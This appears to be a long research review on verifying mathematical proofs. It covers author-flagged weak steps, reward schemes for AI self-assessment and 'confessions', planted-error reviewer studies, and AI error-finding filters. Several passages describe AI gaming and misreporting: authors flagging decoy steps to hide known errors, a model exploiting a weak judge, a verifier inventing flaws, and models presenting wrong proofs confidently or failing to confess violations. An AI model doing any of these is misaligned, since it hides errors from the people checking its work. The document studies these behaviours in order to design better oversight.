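With c = 0.6, the probability is about 64%. If the author has put the flags on sound steps as decoys, c is zero and the probability falls to about 11%. The checker would then have done better to ignore the flags.

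The break-even point is c = 0.1, which is also how often four randomly placed flags would cover the error. Flags therefore only need to be better than chance to be useful.

Assuming a single error is fairly realistic. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI models on research-level proofs, found that models tend to make very few mistakes per solution, often a single false claim that makes the problem much easier. The LeanSide study of student proofs, by Guo and colleagues, counted 117 wrong steps in 57 flawed proofs, or about two each. With two errors among the 40 steps, eight random checks would find at least one 36% of the time, so flags would add less.

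### What authors know about their own errors

The closest test of the first premise is discouraging. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four small open models solve school and competition problems and, after each step, state their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each flawed attempt. At that step, the models' average confidence was between 95.3% and 99.9%.

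The four models' confidence in the solution so far rarely fell when they made a mistake. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of its first errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The other three models' confidence fell that much at no more than 1.6% of their first errors.

Flagging the weakest steps only requires ranking them, so an overconfident model could still do it if it rated unsound steps even slightly lower than sound ones. Theron measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sound step gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would score 0.5, and the four models scored between 0.500 and 0.561.

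In the example with 40 steps, an AUROC of 0.561 is almost useless. If the ratings of sound and unsound steps follow bell curves of equal width, the error would be among the four lowest-rated steps about 14% of the time. The checker would then catch it 24% of the time, compared with 20% for random checks. For the four lowest-rated steps to include the error 60% of the time, the AUROC would have to be about 0.86. These figures are rough, partly because Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as unsound.

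Current frontier models may not do as badly. The four models date from 2024, the largest has under 15 billion parameters, and they gave their ratings while still writing. An author who compares the steps after finishing the proof might do better.

People misjudge proofs too, even with expert help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten attempts by an internal model at the First Proof project's first batch of problems. OpenAI staff chose the best of several attempts on some problems, and sometimes asked the model to expand a proof after expert feedback. They initially thought the attempt at Problem 2 was likely correct, but changed their minds after reading the official commentary and outside analysis. They still gave five others a high chance of being correct. Calling the Problem 2 attempt "likely correct" gave readers no hint of which steps to check most carefully.

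### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Training can improve a model's judgement of its own proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that writes a proof, lists any problems with it, and gives it a grade of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Before it was trained to judge its own proofs, the model tended to call them correct even when a separate verifier, a model trained on experts' grades, easily found flaws in them.

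Provided that the output follows the required format, the author's reward is

0.76 × (proof grade) + 0.24 × (grading accuracy) × (analysis quality).

The verifier grades the proof. Grading accuracy is 1 minus the gap between the author's grade and the verifier's. A third model, the meta-verifier, scores the quality of the analysis by checking whether the listed problems exist and justify the grade.

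A fatally flawed proof earns nothing if the author calls it perfect, but 0.24 if the author grades it 0 and correctly explains why. A rigorous proof earns 0.76 even if the author wrongly grades it 0, and the full 1 if the author recognises that it is rigorous. The author therefore gains by admitting that a proof is flawed, but gains more by writing a rigorous one.

Shao and colleagues introduced meta-verification because a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right grade received full reward even if it had invented the flaws it listed. They trained a separate model, the meta-verifier, to score the quality of the verifier's analyses. Once that score counted towards the verifier's reward, the average score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also produced these scores, part of the increase could come from the verifier learning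 to score higher without improving its analyses.

The trained author learned to recognize some of its own errors. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it worked on 32 proofs of each, and the proofs it graded highest were significantly better than average according to the verifier. When it failed to solve a competition problem completely, it typically identified the real issues in its proof. This is the best evidence for the first premise, but it concerns olympiad problems, and Shao and colleagues don't say how often the author missed a real issue.

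However, the reward doesn't encourage the author to flag weak steps. The verifier's grade for the proof doesn't depend on the author's self-assessment, so the author maximizes its reward by predicting the most likely grade. An author that is 80% sure its proof is rigorous should therefore declare it perfect and list no problems, and the checker would never learn which step caused the remaining doubt.

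The reward also uses the verifier's grade in place of the proof's actual correctness. Suppose the verifier passes a proof that the author knows is flawed. The author earns 0.76 if it admits the flaw and grades the proof 0, but 1 if it calls the proof perfect and the verifier accepts that analysis too.

### Getting the author to say so

The results of Schmitt and colleagues' *IMProofBench* give little reason to expect models to flag uncertainty unprompted. The benchmark has 77 problems, including 23 that were open research questions when their authors contributed them. Even on these, models almost always gave a definite answer, although users strongly preferred an abstention to a convincing but wrong proof. The models' proofs presented mistakes confidently, for instance by attributing a crucial claim to a "well-known result", much as the systems in First Proof's second batch glossed over the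 hardest steps.

Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that the models knew their arguments were wrong, though they often couldn't see the models' reasoning. The models may have had no doubts to report. But a model's willingness to express doubt seems to vary separately from its ability. In one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's logic tasks, a model could declare that a step had no justification. Several weak models never did so wrongly, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou think this is probably because some training favours attempting an answer over abstaining.

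First Proof's third batch penalised wrong answers to encourage abstention. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a solution, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research* that blank answers and results a system acknowledged as partial scored zero. They point out that this scoring makes the burden of reading incorrect proofs part of the evaluation.

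If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, an author with probability p of being right expects 2p − 1 points from submitting, so submitting is worthwhile only if p is above one half. The second batch had no such penalty, so any chance of success made submitting worthwhile.

Anthropic's system, Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted solutions to only five of the ten problems, and three were correct. GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten and got seven right, so Siege's submissions were no more reliable despite being selective, though the numbers are tiny and the underlying models differ. Siege did spare the referees up to five wrong proofs. The penalty didn't keep Humanize, a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, from submitting wrong proofs, since every solution it submitted had major errors. First Proof's press release also leads with the number of problems solved, which wrong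 answers don't reduce, so a developer who cares mainly about that number still has reason to submit everything.

This scoring rewards abstaining and admitting known gaps, but it doesn't reward naming the weakest step of a proof that the author thinks is probably right. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a closer method, which trains a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. After the model answers, a further message asks it for a "confession" that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

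In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. It then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. The equivalent in a proof would be an author calling a lemma standard and later admitting that nobody had checked it.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. That appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. For example, if the model broke an instruction in half of its responses, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

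OpenAI also trained the model with a weak judge, which the model learned to exploit in its main answers. Its confessions still became more accurate, because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

A flag rule could use the same separation by requiring the flags in a second output and never lowering the proof's grade because of them. That would help with the second premise but not the first. Almost all of the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Kelley presumably didn't notice his mistake either, so he would have had nothing to confess. A rule requiring flags would still have made him pick a step, but he might have picked the wrong one.

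### How a checker uses a flag

The third premise has some support, at least for AI checkers. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, judge AI solutions to research problems. Its AUROC was 0.68 for separating flawed solutions from valid ones when it judged whole solutions, and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time.

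Each proposed error in that experiment included a claim and a reason it might be wrong, which is much more specific than a mark in the margin. That is a good reason to require a sentence with every flag. If Kelley had written only "this claim is delicate", a checker might have counted ancestors in a few ordinary examples and moved on. The flag "Assumes that no point is its own ancestor" gives the checker a specific statement to test, and an example with one point in each set is enough to refute it.

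The checker should see the flags before the author tries to fix anything. In a second experiment, Theron changed the confidence that a model had stated at its first wrong step and let it continue. Setting the confidence to 10% rather than 95% raised the model's chance of recovering by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. But when Theron inserted doubt after correct steps, models abandoned valid reasoning, and the share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 points. If an author flags four steps and the derivation has one error, at least three of the flags are on correct steps. An author who automatically rewrites all four may introduce a new error, even if the rewrite fixes the original one.

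A separate checker can also flag weak steps, which avoids relying on the author's honesty. But if the checker is another model, it may miss the same errors as the author. Schmitt and colleagues found that different models sometimes took the same invalid shortcut, so a user could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Decoys and excessive flagging

An author can easily game the requirement by flagging steps that look difficult but are sound. Kelley could have flagged "f maps A_I onto B_I" because infinite sets are often tricky. A checker would have found the claim true, since a point with infinitely many ancestors still has infinitely many after one more application of f. After confirming the flagged step, the checker might well have trusted the claim about A_E. An author can also do this sincerely, by flagging the kinds of step that textbooks warn about instead of the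 steps that received the least thought.

Flagging also fails if the author flags too many steps. If an author flags all 40 steps, the checker must again choose eight at random. If the author flags 20, including the wrong one, checking eight of those at random will catch the error 40% of the time, well below the 64% that four fairly good flags would give. The rule should therefore fix the number of flags, perhaps at one for every ten steps.

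Authors could get around a fixed number of flags by changing what counts as a step. An author could pack a page of argument into one flagged step, so that the checker runs out of time, or split routine algebra into dozens of steps to get more flags. Limiting how much text a flag can cover, and basing the number of flags on the length of the proof, would make both tricks harder.

Countering decoys requires random checks of unflagged steps and a penalty for errors found there. The penalty has to be large. Suppose an accepted proof earns one point and a rejected one earns nothing. An author that knows about an error and flags it gets no points, because the checker will find it. If it flags four sound steps instead, the checker's four random checks miss the error eight times out of nine. For hiding the error to score worse on average than flagging it, the penalty for an unflagged error must exceed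 eight points. A penalty of one point, the most that First Proof imposes, would still leave the author with 0.78 points on average. A smaller penalty can work in First Proof because its referees read the whole proof.

Large penalties make false alarms harmful to honest authors, so a second checker should confirm an error before the author is penalized for it. Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, this checker only assesses the reported error, which is a narrower job than rereading the proof. Penalties also can't make an author flag an error it doesn't suspect. At best, they encourage it to look harder before choosing which steps to flag.

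The share of found errors that are in flagged steps can overstate how well the flags work, because the checker is more likely to find an error in a flagged step. Suppose an author places its four flags at random, and they cover the error in 10% of flawed proofs. The checker finds all of those errors but only a ninth of the errors in the other 90%, which adds another 10% of the flawed proofs. Half of the errors found are then in flagged steps, even though the flags were random. Counting each error found in an unflagged step nine times corrects for this. A simpler test is to collect some proofs with known errors, ask the author for flags without revealing the errors, and count how many errors the flags cover. With ten such proofs, random flags would cover about one error, and flags as good as those in the earlier example would cover about six.

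## Checklists and assigned reading tasks for human reviewers

Modules, case tables and weak-step flags all need the author's cooperation. An editor who receives an ordinary prose proof can't count on that, but can still tell the reviewers how to read it. The main options are:

- Free reading: the editor asks whether the proof is correct and leaves the method to the reviewer, as journals usually do.
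- A checklist: every reviewer answers the same questions, such as "Do the cases cover every possibility?"
- An assigned task: each reviewer looks for one kind of error and follows a procedure for finding it, such as listing every theorem the proof cites, looking up its conditions and checking that the proof meets them.
- Signing off each step: the reviewer goes through the proof in order and writes down why each step follows, or admits to not having checked it.

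Most experiments on reviewers' instructions come from medicine and software. Researchers gave many reviewers the same document and counted how many of its known errors the reviewers found.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses each. Some had to sign their reports, and some received a copy without the authors' names, but neither measure changed how many weaknesses they found. Reviewers who weren't given the names did have about half the odds of recommending rejection, so counting rejections is a poor way to measure how much reviewers notice.

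A larger trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a training session, some received a self-study package, and the rest had no training. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and the training had only a slight effect.

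Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, reviewed ten trials of reviewer training. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reports that in one trial with 418 reviewers, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. This trial is probably the BMJ trial again, so it doesn't add independent support.

Cochrane also covers two trials in which journals emailed reviewers to remind them of checklist items. The share of items that the papers adequately reported rose by about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against checklists, because the trials measured how complete the papers were rather than how many errors the reviewers found, and reviewers can ignore an email. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites another trial, in which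 the journal added a separate review based on reporting guidelines. The extra review may have improved the papers slightly, but the result was inconclusive.

### Assigned searches in software

Software engineers have compared the instructions more directly. Before writing a program, they often write a requirements specification, a description of what the program must do, and have a team inspect it for faults. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared three inspection methods in an experiment with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers.

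The reviewers worked in teams of three, and each had two hours to read each specification alone. The specification for a water-level monitor had 42 known faults and the one for a car's cruise control had 26, none of them planted by the researchers. All the reviewers received a list of fault types. Some got nothing else, some also got a checklist with questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?", and some got a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. In each scenario team, one member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

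The teams found these percentages of the known faults:

| Reviewers and specification | Free reading | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43 | 41 | 57 |
| Students, cruise control | 31 | 24 | 45 |
| Professionals, water level | 24 | 17 | 43 |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27 | 15 | 33 |

Scenarios did best in every row and checklists did worst. The gap between the checklist and free reading was statistically significant among the professionals but could be due to chance among the students. Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and come with no method for answering them. For example, a reviewer who hasn't noticed a problem can easily answer yes to "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"

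The scenarios also had a surprisingly large effect, given that by the researchers' own estimate they addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist did. The professionals using them still found 38% of all known faults, so they must have either caught most of the faults they were looking for or noticed many others.

One reason for caution is that each figure for the professionals is the average of only two teams. Another is that scenario teams, unlike the others, both had a procedure to follow and divided the work between their members, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Most importantly, Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio independently repeated the experiment with the original investigators' materials in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (1997) and found no evidence that scenarios helped. They mention differences in culture and skills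 as a difficulty in reusing the materials. Later experiments with related techniques have also given mixed results.

Meetings didn't help either group. Reviewers read alone, then met in teams to compile a joint list of faults. In their meetings, the professionals found another 5.0% of the faults but left out 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that reviewers forgot those faults or that colleagues talked them out of reporting them. An editor can avoid such losses by collecting written reports before the reviewers confer.

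### How far the results apply to proofs

The BMJ reviewers found about 29% of the major errors in the first medical paper. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one of the paper's nine is about 95%. But a flawed proof may contain only one error, as Kelley's essentially does, and the reviewer then has a 29% chance of catching it. Reviewers who are good enough to keep bad trials out of a journal could therefore let most flawed proofs through.

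In other respects a proof should be easier to check. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context, which a reader may be unable to judge from the text. A proof should contain or cite everything it relies on, so a specialist with enough time can settle any doubt.

Software specifications have more in common with proofs, because their definitions have to stay consistent and their stated conditions have to cover every situation. But a specification isn't an argument for a conclusion, so its reviewers rarely have to judge whether one statement follows from another. Kelley's error is in an inference of that kind. We can't simply apply the software percentages to proofs, though vague questions would probably do little good in either field.

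### Where readers of proofs look

*Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, by Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, summarises a 2012 study in which Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of undergraduates and mathematicians as they read proofs. The undergraduates focused more on the algebra and less on the surrounding words, which often state the logical claims. The mathematicians moved back and forth between lines more often, in a way that suggested they were working out how one line followed from another.

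Other studies in the same review describe students who read too little, not students who can't reason. In one, students rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument, and some accepted arguments in which they had found a logical flaw. In another, students checked whether each statement was true but not whether the principle used to derive it was valid. A reader with that habit would miss the flaw in a proof like Kelley's, where the theorem and the final function are both correct.

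Ahmad, Karas and colleagues, in *How Do We Read Formal Claims?* (2023), tested error finding directly. They put mistakes in seven proofs about algorithms from a standard textbook and showed the proofs to 34 computer science students while a camera tracked the students' eyes. In a proof about the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for instance, the induction started from the wrong case. Each screen had the algorithm, a figure, the proof and four possible answers, including that the proof had no mistakes.

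Students who had taken more theory courses and passed a screening test looked at the text of the proof more but did no better than the others. Students who scored well switched their attention between the parts of the screen significantly more often. This is consistent with the mathematicians' eye movements, but it doesn't show that telling people to look back and forth would make them better checkers, since strong readers may look back because they have noticed something odd. The answer options also suggested possible errors, which referees don't get. Every proof contained a mistake, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

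### Explaining each line

Self-explanation training does change how people read proofs. It teaches readers to pause at each line and explain to themselves how it follows from earlier lines or from what they already know. Hodds and colleagues gave students a short booklet on the technique and then a proof to read. The trained students scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test than untrained students. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average trained student beat about 83% of the untrained ones. In a second experiment, trained students moved their attention around the proof more often, as mathematicians do. In a third experiment, 15 minutes with the booklet during a lecture improved comprehension, and the benefit lasted.

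These results are better than those of most attempts to rewrite proofs for students, including the structured proofs that Fuller and colleagues tested. But they are measures of comprehension. Hodds and colleagues describe a model of comprehension with seven parts, from knowing what the symbols mean to applying the method elsewhere, and none of them is finding an error.

A reader can understand a proof without finding its errors, because it is possible to explain a false step fluently. Asked why f maps A_E onto B_O in Kelley's proof, a conscientious student would probably answer "one more ancestor", which describes Kelley's thinking well but is wrong. Hodds and colleagues cite earlier work by Renkl arguing that self-explanations are often faulty.

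Signing off each step has the same weakness. It forces the reviewer to look at every line, which should help them catch unjustified steps and misused citations. But when a reason is missing, the reviewer may fill the gap without noticing, or supply a false reason and sign. The instruction should also tell reviewers to ask, for every reason they had to supply, what would have to be true for it to work and whether the author has shown it.

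### Human reviewers and AI

Two studies from 2026 looked at how people check proofs now that AI can write both the proofs and the comments on them.

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared human and model grading in a university course. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and OpenAI's o3-mini, a small and by now old model, separately graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The two human grades for the mathematics matched 87% of the time. The 20 disagreements, out of 150 pairs of grades, often arose because one grader had missed an error. The model's grade matched the graduate grade 67% of the time and the undergraduate grade 63%.

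When the model and the humans disagreed, the model had often found a real mistake but penalized it more severely. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for taking a different route from the instructor's solution. On the last part of the question, where earlier mistakes could carry over, the model agreed with either group of assistants only a third of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 93% of the time.

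Thirteen other assistants then ranked feedback on the same answers without knowing who had written it. When feedback from both human graders was available, the model's came first in 28 of 81 rankings, just ahead of the graduate assistants' 25. Those ranking the feedback found the model's a helpful starting point for work with serious mistakes, but too long for work that was mostly right.

That supports using a model to draft comments, but it doesn't show that AI feedback helps people catch errors. The graders never saw the model's comments before grading, and the 13 assistants were judging the quality of the feedback, not looking for flaws. An experiment on error detection would need to give some graders a model's list of suspected errors, some of them false, and compare their detection and false rejection rates with those of graders working alone.

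The other study concerns reviewers' reports on research mathematics. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten AI-generated results, with Lean versions of the main theorems. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of the prose proofs. The review project asked reviewers to state what they had checked, how uncertain they were and whether they had used AI. One reviewer confirmed an important constant but said they hadn't rederived all of the estimates.

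Sienicki and Sienicki sort the findings into four groups:

- A confirmed error, such as a false statement or a working counterexample.
- An unresolved gap, where a necessary step lacks enough justification to verify.
- An omission in the writing, which a reader can fill without changing the claim.
- Incomplete verification, where the reviewer didn't check deeply enough to say.

These categories would help any editor. Two reviewers of the eighth result found no confirmed error, but one asked for minor revisions and the other asked for major ones because some passages seemed too compressed to check. An editor who saw only the verdicts might think the reviewers disagreed about whether the proof was right.

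No confirmed error in a main result survived the audit. This is weak evidence about the reviewers' detection rate, because nobody planted errors and Lean had already certified the formal theorems. The prose could still contain a flaw like Kelley's, a bad argument for a true theorem.

The audit records a false alarm in which a reviewer objected to a formula in the sixth result, using apparently sound mathematics. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar from above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The reviewer withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Any protocol should tell reviewers to check the original before reporting an error that depends on a sign, an index or a bar.

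### Which instruction finds Kelley's error?

Generations of readers without assigned tasks missed the error, and reviewers using a typical checklist would probably miss it too. They would confirm that the cases cover everything and that the proof uses its assumption that f and g are one-to-one. When checking that every step has a reason, a strict reviewer would object to "observe", but most would think of "one more ancestor" and tick the box.

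An assigned task could work better: "Choose the smallest nonempty sets the theorem allows, and work out every object the proof defines." This leads directly to the example with one point in each set, which refutes the claim about A_E.

Kelley's claim about A_E fails for every pair of nonempty finite sets, so the reviewer doesn't need to choose the example carefully. If A and B are finite and there are one-to-one functions in both directions, every point has a predecessor, so tracing its ancestors leads round a cycle. Readers probably miss this because the theorem is obvious for finite sets, which gives them little reason to try a finite example.

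The task "Wherever the proof counts something, check that it never counts the same thing twice" would also work, but it is easy to write once the error is known. The instruction about small examples is a more convincing test because an editor could plausibly give it to a reviewer of any proof about sets and functions. That instruction would not help with a proof whose only flaw is an invented citation, so one task can't replace all the others.

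### Polished answers and ticked boxes

Authors who know the checklist can write to satisfy it. If they expect reviewers to check that every step has a reason, they will give one for every step, but a reason can be false, as Kelley's would have been. If they expect reviewers to check that the conditions of each theorem are stated, they can copy those conditions from a textbook without showing that the conditions hold. The proof then looks more careful to a reviewer who is checking for those features.

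Tasks that require work are harder to satisfy by rewording. If a journal had required Kelley to work through the one-point example, he would have either found the error or had to write something plainly false. The reviewer should choose the example, because Kelley, choosing for himself, might well have picked two infinite sequences with no cycles, where all his claims are true.

Reviewers can also game a protocol by ticking twelve boxes in a minute and having a model fill in the comments. An editor can make this harder by asking for evidence of the work: the example and the sets it produced, the page on which the cited theorem appears, or the place where the proof uses each assumption. An editor could also follow the medical researchers and occasionally plant a false step in a reviewer's copy, with the reviewers' consent in advance. That would measure how often reviewers catch errors, but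 it would take up their time, and the editor would have to tell them afterwards which step was false.

Giving reviewers different tasks reduces overlap, but the tasks have to cover most of the likely flaws. Suppose each of three reviewers, reading freely, has an independent 30% chance of catching a certain flaw. Together they catch it 66% of the time. Now suppose each gets a different task, which raises the chance to 60% for flaws the task covers but lowers it to 15% for all others. The three then catch a flaw covered by one of the tasks 71% of the time, and any other flaw only 39% of the time. With these numbers, assigning tasks catches more flaws than free reading only if the tasks cover more than about five flaws in six. If an editor isn't confident of that, leaving one reviewer without a task would be safer.

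The editor can also publish a long list of possible tasks and draw a few at random after submission. Honest authors can then use the list to check their own work, but nobody can polish only the parts that reviewers will examine. Each task should be one that an author can prepare for only by doing the mathematics, such as working through an example of the reviewer's choosing. A task like "confirm that the proof is complete" doesn't meet that standard.

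## Checkers told to find errors

The broadest task an editor can assign is to find an error of any kind. Most recent work on this instruction uses AI checkers because a model can repeat the search dozens of times on the same proof, which human reviewers would not do.

### What the question changes

Asking a checker "Where is the error?" instead of "Is this proof correct?" should raise the detection rate, because the checker has to test particular steps to name a wrong one and give a reason. A checker asked only whether the proof is correct can read to the end, notice nothing wrong and say yes. Asking for the error should also raise the false rejection rate, because the question presupposes an error, and a checker that finds none may wrongly conclude that a correct step is flawed.

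Only the closer reading is a real improvement. A checker that merely objects more readily will also catch more flaws, but by rejecting more derivations overall, including correct ones.

A checker asked the first question about Kelley's proof can easily give the wrong answer. The Schroeder–Bernstein theorem is famous and true, so a checker who knows it has little reason to doubt a textbook's proof.

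Models seem to lean towards accepting proofs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProofVerifier* that the models they were training as checkers often began by passing a proof with a short endorsement instead of locating the decisive error. Huang and colleagues found that strong and weak models accepted almost the same share of valid proofs and differed mainly in how many flawed ones they caught.

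The grader in Dang and colleagues' problem-solving system treats every solution as "guilty until proven innocent". On 1,000 AI solutions that people had also graded, it caught 83% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejected 26% of the valid ones. A more conventional grading prompt caught 68% and wrongly rejected 6%. Both rates were higher with the "guilty until proven innocent" instruction, as expected, but the conventional prompt also included a reference solution, which may have affected the results.

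Dang and colleagues accept the extra false rejections because, in their system, a rejection only makes the solver try again. Someone looking for a rare correct proof among many bad ones can lose it to a false rejection.

### Searching first, judging afterwards

Nie and colleagues designed a method, OSVerify, to keep the benefit of a determined search without the false alarms. It divides the work between two components, which can both run on the same model.

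The error proposer reads the whole solution and lists possible errors. It then splits the solution into halves, then quarters, and searches each piece separately with the full solution still in view. For each proposed error, it must identify a step and explain how the error could invalidate the solution. The proposer is told to flag an important step in borderline cases, because someone else will check the objection.

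The error validator receives the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It classifies the error as not real, real but minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. It votes 16 times on each proposed error, and the solution's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives. OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

The idea is that judging a specific objection is easier than finding one. The earlier AUROC figures, 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors, seem to support this, but they aren't strictly comparable because people labelled the solutions, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the proposed errors. Even a good validator can't help if the proposer never lists the real error.

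A fairer comparison is the share of flawed solutions each method rejects when both must stay under the same false rejection rate. Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and rejects it if enough of those judgments are negative. They deliberately used weak models, to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. With gpt-oss-120b, the detection rates in per cent were:

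| Solutions | False rejections allowed | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | None | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Putnam competition | 5% | 38 | 70 | 90 |
| Hard2Verify | None | 61 | 83 | 82 |
| Hard2Verify | 5% | 69 | 85 | 83 |
| First Proof | None | 30 | 50 | 58 |
| First Proof | 5% | 36 | 58 | 62 |

At the 5% limit, OSVerify left people with 46% fewer flawed solutions to read than voting did, averaged over the three sets. Training the validator increased the reduction to 57%. Extra computing doesn't explain the difference, because raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 barely improved voting.

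On the Putnam solutions, OSVerify gained nothing at the strictest setting unless the validator had been trained, because a few valid solutions drew an objection that won all 16 votes. Any threshold high enough to accept those solutions would have rejected nothing. In a related test that required a unanimous vote, OSVerify still rejected two of the 50 valid solutions.

I am cautious about the trained validator's jump from 0 to 86%, because all the valid Putnam solutions were official ones and models had written all the flawed ones. The validator trained partly on other Putnam solutions, so it may have learned to recognise the style of an official solution. On First Proof problems, where models had also written many of the valid solutions, training helped much less.

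Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the solutions they were testing, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic. When they set the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, aiming for at most 5% false rejections, OSVerify caught 45 of 58 flawed solutions and wrongly rejected 4% of the valid ones, while voting caught none of the flawed solutions.

With stronger commercial models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision, so these flaws were of Kelley's kind or milder. OSVerify also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake. Nie and colleagues don't say how many of OSVerify's objections to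 these papers were wrong, so the case studies show that it can find mistakes but not how often its objections are right.

Kelley's own proof could still pass even if the proposer finds its flaw. Suppose the proposer raises two objections: Kelley assumes without explanation that A and B have no points in common, and a point might be its own ancestor. The validator should dismiss the first as minor, since relabelling the points fixes it. The second is the real flaw, but the theorem is true and the repair is short, so the validator might call that minor too. An editor can guard against this by asking to see the minor objections along with the verdict.

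### What a filter saves an expert

Nie and colleagues measure the benefit of a filter by how many proofs an expert has to read for each valid one that gets through. If p is the share of valid proofs among the candidates, TNR the detection rate and FNR the false rejection rate, the average number of proofs to read is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

The 1 is the valid proof itself, and the fraction is the number of flawed proofs that come through with it.

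Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate proofs are valid, so p is 5%, and the filter has a detection rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 5%. On average, it passes 190 of the 950 flawed proofs and 47.5 of the 50 valid ones. The expert then reads five proofs for every valid one kept, compared with 20 without the filter.

With these values of p and FNR, the formula simplifies to 1 + 20(1 − TNR), so for each extra percentage point of detection, the expert reads 0.2 fewer proofs per valid one. At the detection rates in the table's First Proof row, the expert would read about 14 proofs per valid one with voting and about nine with OSVerify.

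The formula can't be the only goal, because it ignores the valid proofs a filter rejects. A filter that rejects 95% of flawed proofs but also half of the valid ones reduces the reading to 2.9 proofs per valid one kept. That is less reading than the filter in the example requires, but it loses 25 of the 50 valid proofs instead of two or three. This is why Nie and colleagues set the false rejection rate first, then try to detect as many flaws as possible.

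The saving also shrinks when more of the candidates are valid. If half are valid, the same filter reduces the reading from two proofs to 1.2. And the formula assumes nobody looks at the rejected proofs. If experts have to review the objections before rejecting anything, that time should count too.

### When one objection is enough

Under pessimistic aggregation, several checkers read a proof, and a single objection is enough to reject it. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting was almost useless for catching flaws. Most checkers miss a subtle error, so the few who find it are outvoted.

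Suppose nine independent readings each have a 30% chance of noticing a certain error. The majority rule, which rejects a proof if at least five readings object, catches the error about 10% of the time, while the pessimistic rule, which rejects a proof if any reading objects, catches it 96% of the time. But if each reading also has a 3% chance of objecting to a valid proof, the pessimistic rule rejects 24% of valid proofs, and the majority rule rejects almost none.

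The rates Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-5-mini, described earlier, show the trade-off. If one candidate proof in 20 were valid, pessimistic checking would mean that the expert reads about five proofs for each valid one kept, instead of about eight, but it would also reject seven more of every hundred valid proofs.

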